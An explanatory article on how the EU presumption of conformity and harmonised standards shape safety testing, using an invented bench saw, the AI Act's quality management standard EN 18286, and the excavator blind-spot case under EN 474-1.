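# How the presumption of conformity and harmonised standards affect AI safety evaluation

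## What does it mean for a product to be presumed to conform?

The presumption of conformity is a rule of European Union product law. If a product meets a harmonised standard, public authorities must assume that it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show that it does not. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The presumption applies only once the Commission has cited the standard, meaning that it has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Manufacturers have sold machines, toys and medical devices in Europe under this rule for decades. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies the same rule to AI, and the Commission cited the first standard under it in October 2026.

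It is too early to observe how citing a standard affects AI safety evaluation, which is the testing of AI models and systems for dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour, unreliability or failure of safeguards. Companies might do only the testing that a cited standard specifies, but the standard might also lead careless companies to test more than they otherwise would. Most of the evidence comes from the older sectors, and understanding it requires some knowledge of the legal rules. These are easier to follow with an invented example, a bench saw for home workshops that a small firm wants to sell across the EU.

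### Broad goals in the law, details in the standards

Under the older method of EU lawmaking, authorities wrote the technical specifications for each product. *The 'New Approach'*, an explainer from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), one of the bodies that write European standards, notes that this method survives for cars, food and cosmetics. Ministers replaced it for most industrial goods through the Council of the European Union's *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach*. They did so largely to help trade, because differing national rules kept goods out of neighbouring markets. They also wanted to halt "the proliferation of excessively technical separate Directives for each product".

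Under the New Approach, legislators set only essential requirements, the broad safety goals that every product must meet, and standards bodies turn those goals into technical detail. The standards are voluntary, but national authorities must presume that a product that follows them meets the essential requirements. A manufacturer may use another method, but must then prove that the product meets those requirements.

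For the saw, one essential requirement is roughly that the machine be designed so that nobody can touch its moving parts and get hurt, or be fitted with guards where that is impossible. The law doesn't specify the shape of the guard or its distance from the blade. CEN describes essential requirements as results to attain or risks to deal with, which leaves the solution to the supplier and keeps the law from going out of date with each new design. But the Council of the European Union wanted the requirements to be precise enough to enforce, and precise enough for a certification body to judge a product against them when no standard existed. If nobody could tell whether a product met a requirement without consulting the standard, the standard would in practice be mandatory.

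In 2008 legislators turned the approach into a template, the New Legislative Framework. Its core is the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), which supplies model articles, definitions and assessment procedures for later product laws to copy. The decision commits legislators only politically, so a later law may depart from it with reasons. The decision also sets obligatory criteria for notified bodies, the independent organisations that member states designate to assess products or quality systems before sale. The earlier criteria, which differed by sector, had not ensured uniformly good work.

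### From request to citation

The saw's standard begins with a standardisation request, in which the Commission names the legal requirements it wants standards to support. A technical committee then drafts the standard in CEN or CENELEC, CEN's counterpart for electrical products. Experts join the committee through their national standards bodies. For AI, the two organisations set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. According to the European Commission's online FAQ on AI standards, JTC 21's members come from industry, society and academia, and Commission officials attend the meetings but don't take part in the drafting.

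Consultants working for the Commission then check whether the draft satisfies the law and the request. This step, called the HAS assessment, has a history of delays. According to IBF Solutions, a product compliance consultancy, the consultants judge how far the standard represents the directive's requirements. The national standards bodies vote next. If they approve the text, CEN publishes it, and each body must adopt it as an identical national standard.

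The saw-maker can now buy the standard and follow it, but doing so gives no presumption of conformity yet. The European Commission must first decide whether to cite the standard, and its *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016) sets out how. Officials start with the formal questions of whether the request covered this standard, whether the drafting was inclusive and whether anyone has objected. They then identify which legal requirements the standard aims to cover and which clauses are meant to do so. They judge the substance last, asking whether those clauses sufficiently satisfy the law in light of the legal text, the request and the state of the art, meaning the knowledge and practice that the law expects at the time. The Commission can then cite the standard, refuse to cite it, or cite it with a notice stating which requirements it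 satisfies.

The Commission calls a positive result an endorsement based on "sufficient (but not absolute) certainty". It also accepts that the check cannot replace a proper risk assessment, since officials can review only in general terms how the drafters turned their own risk assessment into protective measures. A standard can therefore be cited even if the drafters overlooked a hazard. For example, if they never considered what happens when a user cuts very thin strips of wood, the procedure does not guarantee that a consultant or an official will consider it.

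### How far the presumption reaches

Near the back of the saw's standard is Annex ZA, a table that matches clauses to legal requirements. (Some standards label it ZB or ZZ, and the Commission's general name for it is Annex Z.) It marks the outer limit of the presumption. For the invented saw, a simplified version might look like this:

| Legal requirement | Clause in the standard | Does the saw get the presumption? |
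|---|---|---|
| Prevent contact with moving parts | 5.3, blade guard | Yes |
| Protect the user from electric shock | 5.7, insulation | Yes |
| Reduce noise | None | No |
| None | 6.2, accuracy of the cut | There is nothing to presume |

A firm that follows every clause still has to show by its own means that the saw is quiet enough. The accuracy clause may please customers, but it corresponds to no legal requirement, so the firm can ignore it without legal disadvantage. Article 7 of the machinery law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), limits the presumption to the essential requirements "covered by such a harmonised standard", and Article 40 of the AI Act contains a similar limit.

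Some caution is warranted even when the table is full. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, guidance from a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, warns that citation does not guarantee that a standard covers every necessary aspect. It advises users to look beyond the normative text to all the available information on how complete the standard is. A maker can easily mistake "cited" for "complete", because the Official Journal prints a reference and the gaps show up only in an annex or a notice.

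### What the maker gains

The main benefit of the presumption is that, according to the European Commission, it shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must disprove conformity. Suppose an inspector doubts that the saw's guard meets the legal requirement. If the firm followed clause 5.3, it can point to the clause and its test records, and the inspector needs evidence that the guard still fails the requirement. If the firm designed its own guard, perhaps a better one, it must explain how that guard meets the requirement.

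The other gain, which only some laws offer, concerns conformity assessment, the procedure by which a manufacturer shows that a product meets the law. The European Parliament and Council's 2008 decision sets out procedures ranging from the least to the most stringent, and legislators choose among them according to risk. Under internal control, the least stringent, the manufacturer tests its own product, compiles a technical file and declares conformity. Under type examination, a notified body examines the design, normally with a specimen, and certifies it. In other procedures, the notified body checks finished products or audits the manufacturer's quality management system, meaning its documented procedures for design, testing, monitoring and correction. The assessment remains the manufacturer's obligation under every procedure.

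Bench saws are on the Machinery Directive's list of especially dangerous machines. A firm making one may use internal control if it applies a cited standard that covers all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, it must involve a notified body. For a small firm, avoiding the notified body could easily be worth more than the shift in the burden of proof, since it saves a fee and a wait. It also means that no outsider checks the saw before it is sold.

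The AI Act makes the same trade for one group of products. The rule is in Article 43, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. A provider of a listed biometric system, such as one that identifies people at a distance, may choose internal control if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. It must go to a notified body if no such standards or specifications exist, or if it applied a standard only in part. If the Commission cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body is involved only for the restricted part. For the other sensitive uses on the Act's list, such as employment and education, providers use internal control whether or not they follow a standard. In those areas the presumption changes who must prove what,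 but no outside examiner is involved either way. The Commission has the power to bring notified bodies into those areas later.

Manufacturers now have more freedom on paper to depart from standards. In 1985, the Council of the European Union expected that a manufacturer who did so, "for example in cases of innovation", would need an attestation from an independent body. The 2008 decision contains no such general rule and requires that it be possible to assess essential requirements without standards. In practice, working without standards is harder, as legislators have acknowledged. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, attribute a heavier compliance burden than expected to late standards and late national arrangements for oversight and assessment. The late standards would have mattered much less if manufacturers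 could easily work directly from the legal text.

The presumption does not reduce the firm's responsibility. By putting the CE marking on the saw, the firm declares that the saw meets all applicable requirements, including those missing from Annex ZA, and takes full responsibility for its conformity. Article 47 of the AI Act likewise makes the provider responsible for compliance once it draws up its declaration of conformity.

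### How an authority rebuts it

Suppose the saw has been on sale for two years and hospitals in one country report a run of hand injuries. The national market surveillance authority, which polices products after sale, buys a few saws and tests them. It might find that the factory has been fitting a thinner guard than clause 5.3 requires, in which case the saws never met the standard and the presumption never applied to them. Or it might find that the guard matches the clause exactly but jams on thin strips of wood, so users take it off. The second finding is more awkward because the firm did everything the standard required.

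The authority can act in both situations. The 1985 resolution included a safeguard clause under which a member state must withdraw or restrict a dangerous product even if it carries proof of conformity. The state then tells the Commission whether the cause was a failure to meet the requirements, incorrect application of a standard, or "a shortcoming in the standards themselves". If the Commission agrees that the standard is at fault, it can end the citation, and every other saw-maker relying on the standard then loses the presumption too. Member states can also contest a standard directly through a formal objection.

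Article 79 of the AI Act follows the same pattern, as Osborne Clarke's amended text shows. An authority with sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk must evaluate it against all the Act's requirements, so a provider cannot limit the evaluation to a standard's clauses. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days, or sooner if other product law sets a shorter limit. If the provider fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market. It must notify the Commission and the other member states, and indicate whether shortcomings in a harmonised standard caused the failure to comply. The measure stands if nobody objects within three months. Otherwise, the Commission decides within six months of the notification.

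Article 82 covers high-risk AI systems that comply with the Act but still endanger health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority does not have to rebut the presumption of conformity. It can accept that the provider met every requirement and still order it to remove the risk. The European Commission's *Article 82*, an online edition based on the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, still includes the article after the summer's amendments.

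These powers are strong on paper, but they depend on authorities using them. An authority needs grounds for suspicion before it opens an evaluation and evidence before it closes one. Testing a saw takes a workshop and a technician, while testing an AI system takes access to the system and staff who know how to probe it. The 2008 decision leaves it to member states to give their authorities enough resources. If an authority rarely tests products, the presumption of conformity works much as if it could not be rebutted.

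### Processes, test methods and limits

How much testing a cited standard ensures also depends on its type. Harmonised standards come in three broad types, and one document can combine them.

A process standard governs how the maker works. It might require the saw firm to list hazards, decide how to reduce each one, test the result and keep records. Two firms can both comply and still make saws that differ considerably in safety, because the standard leaves much of the judgement to them. A test-method standard specifies how to measure something, for example by pressing a rod of a given width against the guard with a given force a set number of times. This makes results comparable between firms, but nobody can judge from a result alone whether the saw is good enough. A limit standard sets the result the saw must achieve, for example that the blade must stop within ten seconds of the saw being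 switched off.

Each kind of standard affects testing depth differently. Testing depth covers the range of hazards a maker tests for, the realism of the conditions, the number of trials and the independence of the tester. A limit ensures a definite minimum but gives a firm no legal reason to do better than ten seconds. A test method can improve measurement across a whole industry, but it can also keep firms focused on the rod and the guard after accidents have come to have other causes. Depth varies most under a process standard, because it depends on the firm's own view of its risks and on whoever checks that view.

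The AI standards lean towards prescribing a process rather than fixed thresholds. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that it may not be possible to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. Instead, the standards would mainly ensure that providers can show that the metrics and thresholds they choose are appropriate. If a saw standard worked this way, the manufacturer would choose the blade's stopping time and then have to justify it. The brief adds that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support the presumption of conformity, so a standard must contain verifiable requirements.

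## Which parts of AI testing does the presumption cover today?

As of early December 2026, the presumption covers how a provider organises its testing of a high-risk AI system, but not whether the system performs well enough. A provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes listed in the AI Act, such as hiring and law enforcement, and those that are certain regulated products or safety components of them.

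The Commission has cited only one standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, a process standard on quality management. The standards bodies approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the Digital Policy Alert database entry *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. There is no sign of a second citation since then. In mid-2026, other important AI standards were still public drafts and needed approval, publication and the Commission's review.

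### What Annex ZA covers

Annex ZA of EN 18286 covers two parts of the AI Act, Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1). Article 17(1) requires a provider to have a quality management system and lists the 13 elements it must contain. The first sentence of Article 11(1) requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. The annex does not cover the next part of Article 11(1), on what the documentation must demonstrate.

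CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public draft of October 2025, shows how the clauses match the law. These are the rows that matter most for testing:

| Part of the AI Act | Clause in the public draft | Condition in the public draft |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11(1), first sentence: technical documentation | 8.7.1 | None |
| Article 17(1), opening: have a quality management system | 4.1–4.4, 5.1, 5.3 | Only as far as Article 17 covers the obligations |
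| Article 17(1)(b): design and design verification | 8.3.1, 8.3.2 | None |
| Article 17(1)(c): quality control during development | 8.4 | None |
| Article 17(1)(d): tests before, during and after development | 8.4 | None |
| Article 17(1)(f): data management | 8.5 | None |
| Article 17(1)(g): risk management system | 8.1 | Only if the risk management system complies with Article 9 |
| Article 17(2): scaling the system to the provider's size | None | Not covered |

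The final text differs from the draft in places. For example, the draft table also listed Article 72, on monitoring after sale, which the final standard does not cover. The drafters later added clauses, but verification and validation kept the number 8.4.

The condition on risk management matters a good deal for testing because a provider's risk analysis largely determines which hazards it tests for. The presumption covers that analysis only if it already complies with Article 9. No cited standard covers Article 9, so the provider has to prove compliance by its own means. An authority that thinks a provider overlooked a hazard can therefore challenge the risk analysis without having to overcome a presumption.

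The row on Article 17(2) concerns small firms. The Act lets a provider scale its quality management system to its size as long as it keeps the rigour that compliance requires. If the final standard keeps the draft's exclusion of that provision, a small firm cannot use the presumption to justify how much it left out of its system.

There is also some doubt about the legal basis. The presumption comes from Article 40 of the Act, and the European Commission's revised standardisation request describes it as a presumption of conformity with the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. On a strict reading, citing EN 18286 would give a presumption only for the sentence on documentation. Legislators seem to assume it is broader, because when they amended Article 40 in July 2026, they referred to a presumption covering both the section that contains Articles 9 to 15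 and the section that contains Article 17. The Commission's decision to cite the standard suggests that it takes the same view. A court is unlikely to face the question soon, because the duties do not apply yet.

### What the testing clause requires

Clause 8.4, on verification and validation, is the part of the standard closest to AI safety evaluation. Verification means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets its specifications, and validation means confirming that those specifications are adequate for its intended purpose. These details come from CEN-CENELEC's public draft, so the final wording may differ.

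A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must first write down what the software has to achieve in accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, transparency and human oversight. These requirements must be complete, unambiguous and possible to check. The firm then turns them into specifications and writes a test plan that suits both the intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone below a certain rank without reading their applications.

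The test plan must set out the methods and the "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" that define a pass. It must also follow best practice and describe the test conditions, so that others can reproduce the tests. The firm then keeps written evidence of the results, its conclusions and any action it needs to take.

Validation also follows a documented plan and takes account of the instructions for use. The firm must complete it before the software goes on sale, and must do the same for later modifications, even if they aren't substantial. The firm must also validate the software after development, as often as it decides is necessary, and evaluate the risks in light of the results.

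None of this sets a performance level. Suppose the firm requires its software's shortlists to match those of experienced recruiters in 90% of test cases, while a competitor requires only 75%. Both can comply with clause 8.4, which contains no accuracy threshold, no minimum number of test cases and no list of hazards that every provider must examine.

The firm may also run all the tests itself. For risks to fundamental rights, a note in the draft's definition of verification suggests testing in real-world conditions and a review by independent experts, but both are optional. Clause 8.4 also recommends that providers consider consulting interested parties, such as workers in the case of a recruitment system. The clause uses "should", which marks a recommendation in a standard, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement, so a provider that consults nobody can still comply.

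Even so, the clause is more demanding than the general management standards that many companies already follow. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a set of slides from the British standards and certification body BSI, compares the clause with two international standards. According to the slides, ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, has only generic rules on making products. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management, sets requirements for processes, with controls that a company can select. EN 18286 requires verification and validation of each AI system.

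A firm that now checks its ranking software by trying out a few applications would need a planned test, a stated pass mark and a record of the result. A firm that already tests thoroughly would probably gain little except better records.

The standard also covers testing of parts from other companies. If the ranking software runs on another company's language model, the firm must decide how to verify that the model meets its requirements, and keep records of this. The firm again decides how thorough the verification should be. Under the amended Article 25 of the AI Act, the firm and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply.

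A provider that sets its pass mark too low gets little protection from the presumption. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity with that article. If an authority considers 75% too low for hiring software, it can require the competitor to justify the figure. The competitor could use EN 18286 to show that its testing procedures were in order, but would need other evidence that the result was good enough.

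### The standards still in preparation

Most of the technical substance is meant to come from other standards. Annex B of CEN-CENELEC's public draft maps most of them to articles of the Act:

| Subject | Number | Latest known stage | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Submitted for enquiry, May 2026 | 9 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | In preparation | 10 |
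| Bias | prEN 18283 | In preparation | 10(2)(f) and (g), through the data standard |
| Trustworthiness, part 1 | prEN 18229-1 | Submitted for enquiry, May 2026 | 12 to 14, as planned in 2025 |
| Trustworthiness, part 2: accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | In preparation | 15 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public draft, July 2026 | 15 |
| Conformity assessment | Unclear | In preparation | 43 |

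At the enquiry stage, national standards bodies and other interested parties comment on a draft. Two CEN-CENELEC drafts, *prEN 18228* (2026) on risk management and *prEN 18229-1* (2026) on trustworthiness, reached this stage in May. The Slovenian standards body issued CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, as a draft dated 1 July. The conformity assessment standard's number is unclear because Annex B gives it as 18284, presumably a misprint, since that is the data standard's number.

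The scope of prEN 18229-1 may have narrowed. In October 2025 the drafters expected it to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, which are the subjects of Articles 12 to 14. The May 2026 draft is titled "Logging", but BSI's slides from July still list all three subjects, so the scope may not have changed. If the final standard covers logging alone, providers won't be able to claim the presumption for transparency and human oversight until a separate standard covers them.

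The documents with the most detailed test methods might never give a presumption themselves. CEN and CENELEC are preparing prEN ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating software that processes human language, and prEN 18281, on evaluating software that interprets images. The draft of EN 18286 lists both as supporting standards, separate from the main ones that the drafters expect to have an Annex ZA. According to the draft, some harmonised standards will have no Annex ZA, and the Commission will not cite all of them. If these two remain uncited, they would affect the presumption mainly through the accuracy and robustness standard, provided it refers to them.

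There are many more AI standards than these tables show. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, the joint committee JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. The published ones include technical reports on conformity assessment, data governance and environmental sustainability, and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. A provider may find these documents useful, but following them does not give a presumption of conformity.

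EN 18286 took about a year to go from public draft to citation, which gives a rough idea of how long the other standards may take. At that pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard around May 2027. One example is weak evidence, though, and the drafters of the AI standards have already missed deadlines.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 to temporarily let a draft standard skip the formal vote if its enquiry went well. The drafters then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first edition could therefore reach the Commission with weaknesses that commenters had already pointed out.

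### When the duties begin

Providers do not yet have to meet the requirements that these standards support. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. These duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, instead of 2 August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The provider of the ranking software can follow EN 18286 now, but the presumption will have no practical effect until the provider's Article 17 duty starts.

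If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once the provider significantly changes its design. Recital 39 of the amending regulation clarifies that a single unit sold in time exempts later units of the same type and model. A product first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale without meeting the duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption may not last long for software that changes often, but it gives firms a reason to launch before the deadline and put off redesigns.

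Legislators also created ways to comply with the AI Act that do not depend on its own standards. An AI system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of digital products, will count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. For some AI systems in regulated products, the Commission may limit specific AI Act requirements where the product's own law already gives equivalent protection. AI testing in those products may then depend partly on standards written for the product. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

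### Machinery takes a separate route

The rules for machinery have changed the most. Suppose the maker of the bench saw adds a camera and an AI system that stops the blade when it detects a hand. The AI system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. If it had also counted as high-risk under the original AI Act, the maker would have had to satisfy both that Act and machinery law.

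EU legislators have moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's product list where sectoral law governs and most of the Act does not apply directly. According to recital 42 of the amending regulation, they wanted to remove overlaps while keeping a consistent level of protection. The Commission must add AI requirements to the 2023 Machinery Regulation, the successor to the Machinery Directive. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

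Until standards or common specifications for high-risk AI exist under machinery law, a machine maker that follows the relevant AI Act standards gets the presumption under the Machinery Regulation. For now, the saw-maker could use EN 18286 for its quality management, but no cited AI Act standard covers how reliably the camera must detect a hand, or how to test this in poor light or when the user wears gloves.

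### When standards replace a notified body

Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body, which is an outside examiner. Article 43(1) lets their providers assess the systems themselves if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the Act's technical requirements. Applying EN 18286 does not qualify them for this, because it covers hardly any of those requirements. If the Commission cited no other standards and adopted no common specifications by December 2027, these providers would have to use a notified body. Once cited standards or common specifications cover the requirements, providers that apply them could choose to assess their own systems.

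AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product counts as high-risk if the product requires third-party assessment. But some product laws, including the one on toys, let a maker avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. Until July 2026, it was unclear whether a maker could still do this once its product contained high-risk AI.

Recital 20 of the European Union's amending regulation makes clear that having high-risk AI in a product does not by itself oblige the maker to use a notified body. If the product's own law offers a choice based on standards, the maker keeps that choice. The recital also implies, less directly, that the AI stays high-risk and must still meet the Act's requirements when the maker uses this option, because it describes the option as available for products containing high-risk AI.

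A recital explains a law but is not binding by itself, so legislators also put the rule on assessment into Article 43(3). Under that article, the maker may avoid the notified body only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI. These requirements include risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

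A ride-on toy car might use high-risk AI to brake before obstacles. Even if its maker has applied standards for every requirement in toy law, the maker cannot use internal control unless every AI requirement also has a cited standard or common specification. If only the human oversight requirement lacked one, the maker would still need a notified body. No maker could qualify for internal control with the standards cited so far.

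Most listed high-risk uses do not require a third-party assessment, and according to recital 20, neither do products whose makers have applied the necessary standards. Naderi and colleagues are therefore wrong to state in their slides that any provider or deployer of high-risk AI will have to undergo one. BSI sells assessment services, which is a reason to check such statements against the law. The presumption depends on meeting the cited standard, which a provider can do without buying a certificate, although the slides present certification to EN 18286 as a possible route to the presumption.

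The choice of assessment procedure affects who checks a provider's tests. Naderi and colleagues explain that a notified body examining a provider's technical documentation can demand more evidence or further tests, and can run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. Under internal control, nobody outside the firm has to look at the tests before the system goes on sale.

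## What did harmonised standards do to the safety testing of machinery?

Machinery makers have assessed most of their own products for decades, so the sector has a long record of what happens when a standard replaces an outside examiner. Standards probably raised the minimum that careless makers had to meet. But in one well-documented failure, makers designed excavators and other earth-moving machines to pass a test that allowed dangerous blind spots, and the test kept its legal status until a member of the public complained.

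### Three layers of standards

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1586* (2023), which lists the cited machinery standards, sorts them into types A, B and C.

A-type standards set out concepts and design principles for all machines. The best known is EN ISO 12100, on risk assessment and risk reduction. A maker that follows it defines how people will use the machine, lists the hazards over the machine's whole life, estimates each risk and decides whether to reduce it. The maker should first try to design the hazard out, then add guards or other protection, and finally warn users about any remaining risk. EN ISO 12100 does not specify how strong a saw's guard must be or how many times to test it. According to the European Commission, applying an A-type standard alone is not enough to ensure conformity, so it does not give a full presumption of conformity.

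B-type standards cover one aspect of safety, such as noise or lighting, or one kind of safeguard, across many machines. Following a B-type standard gives the presumption of conformity only if a C-type standard or the maker's own risk assessment shows that the solution suits the machine. For example, a maker that follows the lighting standard may still have to show that the lighting is adequate for its saw.

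C-type standards cover a single category of machine, and they take precedence where they differ from the other types. They also save the maker the most work. For example, according to its scope, CEN's *EN 474-5:2022* (2022), the standard for hydraulic excavators, deals with all significant hazards of excavators when used together with a general standard for earth-moving machinery. This includes hazards from both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A committee has therefore already done much of the analysis that EN ISO 12100 would otherwise require of each maker. The maker mainly has to confirm that its excavator has no unusual hazards and check it against the standard's clauses.

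The maker must still carry out a risk assessment, and the presumption of conformity from a C-type standard depends on it. But in practice, a maker has little legal incentive to re-examine a hazard that the committee has already dealt with. In the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Machinery Directive* (2018), some respondents also worried that makers consult one standard when their product needs several. Cost may be part of the reason. One respondent said that most standards cost €50 to €200 each, and that a maker usually needs a set of A- and B-type standards to understand a C-type one.

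No equivalent of a C-type standard has been cited under the AI Act yet. EN 18286 is closer to EN ISO 12100, because it leaves each provider to identify the hazards and set the thresholds for passing.

### Who checked the dangerous machines

The Machinery Directive lists 23 categories of especially dangerous machines, including bench saws. Earlier versions of the directive required an outside assessment for machines on the list, but the 2006 version exempts makers that apply cited standards in full. For other makers, a notified body must examine the design or approve the maker's full quality assurance system.

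For its evaluation, the European Commission had consultants ask companies how often they had used each route in the previous five years. They also asked a wider group how well each route protected users:

| Route | Approximate share of assessments | Respondents who called it "very effective" at protecting users |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment of an unlisted machine | 80% | 32% |
| Self-assessment of a listed machine, using standards for all requirements | 10% | 41% |
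| Notified body examines the design of a listed machine | 8% | 49% |
| Notified body approves the quality assurance system for a listed machine | 2% | 29% |

By these estimates, about half of all assessments of listed machines involved no outside examiner. Respondents had the most confidence in examination of the product itself and the least in approval of a quality system. Few companies used quality-system approval, however, so many respondents may have had no experience of it.

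However, when authorities from 13 member states jointly inspected chainsaws and vehicle lifts, both of which are on the list, they found significantly more technical faults in products that a notified body had examined than in self-assessed ones. Every product without a technical fault was self-assessed. The European Commission took this as a sign that outside assessment does not always give makers the reassurance they expect.

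This is some of the best evidence that standards can improve practice, because makers of listed machines may assess their own products only if they apply standards in full. The evidence is still fairly weak. The campaign covered only two kinds of product, and makers were not assigned to a route at random. Firms with capable engineers may have been more likely to apply the standards and assess themselves, while weaker firms went to a notified body. If the inspectors judged products against the standards, products built to those standards would also tend to do better. Some notified bodies may also have done poor work. Respondents complained that these bodies interpreted requirements inconsistently and were losing their knowledge of particular machines, but gave little detail.

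### Self-learning safety components lose the exemption

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the new Machinery Regulation, limits what makers can gain from applying standards. It will apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the directive, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. The regulation splits the list of higher-risk products into two parts. Makers of Part A products must always use a notified body, even if they have applied every relevant standard. Makers of Part B products can still assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications that are specific to that category and cover all the relevant requirements. Makers of unlisted machines continue to assess their own.

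Outside assessment becomes mandatory for machine-learning safety components whose behaviour can evolve. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that these systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to other systems, which might make harm more likely or more severe. The requirement applies whether the maker sells the component separately or builds it into a machine. A machine does not need a new certificate merely because it contains a separately sold component that a notified body has already assessed.

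If the bench saw's camera system kept learning to recognise hands after the saw was sold, a notified body would have to assess it, whatever standards the maker followed. The rule does not apply to software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions. It is less clear whether the rule applies if the maker trains the hand detector in the factory and then freezes it, since the detector no longer learns but nobody programmed its behaviour step by step.

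Legislators have therefore decided that, for self-learning safety functions in machines, following a standard cannot replace an outside examination. They were more lenient in the AI Act, which lets providers of listed biometric systems follow a standard instead of using an outside examiner.

### The blind spots that a standard allowed

EN 474-1 is the general safety standard for excavators, loaders, bulldozers and similar machines. Its clause on the operator's field of view, 5.8.1, relies on an international test, ISO 5006. After fatal accidents in Germany involving machines built to EN 474-1, one person sent two petitions to the European Parliament, claiming that the drivers could not see enough.

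According to CECE (2017), the European trade body for makers of construction machinery, the Commission raised a formal objection to the standard on 27 March 2014. The Commission then examined the standard with representatives of the member states. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/27* (2015), adopted on 7 January, concluded that machines built to the standard did not let the driver see well enough to work without risk to the driver or others. The standard failed two essential requirements, one on seeing danger zones when starting the machine and one on visibility while operating it. The Commission removed the presumption of conformity for clause 5.8.1 and left the rest of the standard's citation in place. The restriction took effect on 28 January.

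The 2006 edition of ISO 5006 required visibility tests at two boundaries. An object 1.5 metres tall had to be visible from the driver's position all along a rectangle drawn 1 metre from the machine. The tester then measured blind spots at ground level on a circle with a 12-metre radius and compared them with the sizes the standard allowed. Malcolm Kent of the Construction Equipment Association, a British trade body, pointed out in iVT International in December 2015 that the standard did not require the driver to see anything between those two boundaries, but that in practice drivers could see a great deal there. The petitioner's main complaint was that the test allowed significant blind spots behind the machine.

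The ISO test object was also too tall, so a machine could pass the test even if its driver could not see a worker crouching beside it. *Earth Moving Machinery* (2015), a safety alert from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, recommended mapping blind spots with an object 1.2 metres tall to represent a crouching person.

Better visibility would probably have prevented some accidents. Pierre Picart chaired the national authorities' task force on earth-moving machinery. In KAN's *Standardization of earthmoving machinery*, he says French research found that better direct visibility could prevent about a third of the accidents or make them much less severe. Even a much stricter test would have left some blind spots, so this finding does not mean that ISO 5006 caused a third of the accidents.

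### What the presumption had replaced

The January 2015 restriction changed the evidence that a maker needed but left the essential requirements on visibility the same. Before it, a maker could simply state that it had followed the standard. Afterwards, the maker also had to explain in its technical file how it had assessed the risk and what it had done to meet the visibility requirements, according to *Engins de terrassement* (2015), an article by KAN's Michael Thierbach in Hygiène et sécurité du travail. The presumption had spared makers from documenting their own analysis of a hazard that the committee had underestimated.

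The Health and Safety Executive acknowledged that ISO 5006 had also driven the design of many current machines, so makers might be unable to improve them immediately. The Executive let makers work towards design changes and, in the meantime, tell users about the remaining blind spots, preferably with a map in the manual. Kent doubted that such maps would prevent many accidents, because people rarely read manuals. Some customers had begun fitting cameras themselves.

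It is hard to say how many makers had only met the test's minimum. The manufacturers said in CECE's *Formal objection against EN 474-1 referring ISO 5006* (2016) that many suppliers had long exceeded it. That is plausible, since customers may pay for a better view, but the paper gives no figures.

The manufacturers' main defence was that the restriction did not make their machines dangerous. Any member state could have acted against an unsafe machine even if it met the standard, but none had done so over visibility. CECE added that the authorities had neither challenged the standard nor initiated the move to end the presumption.

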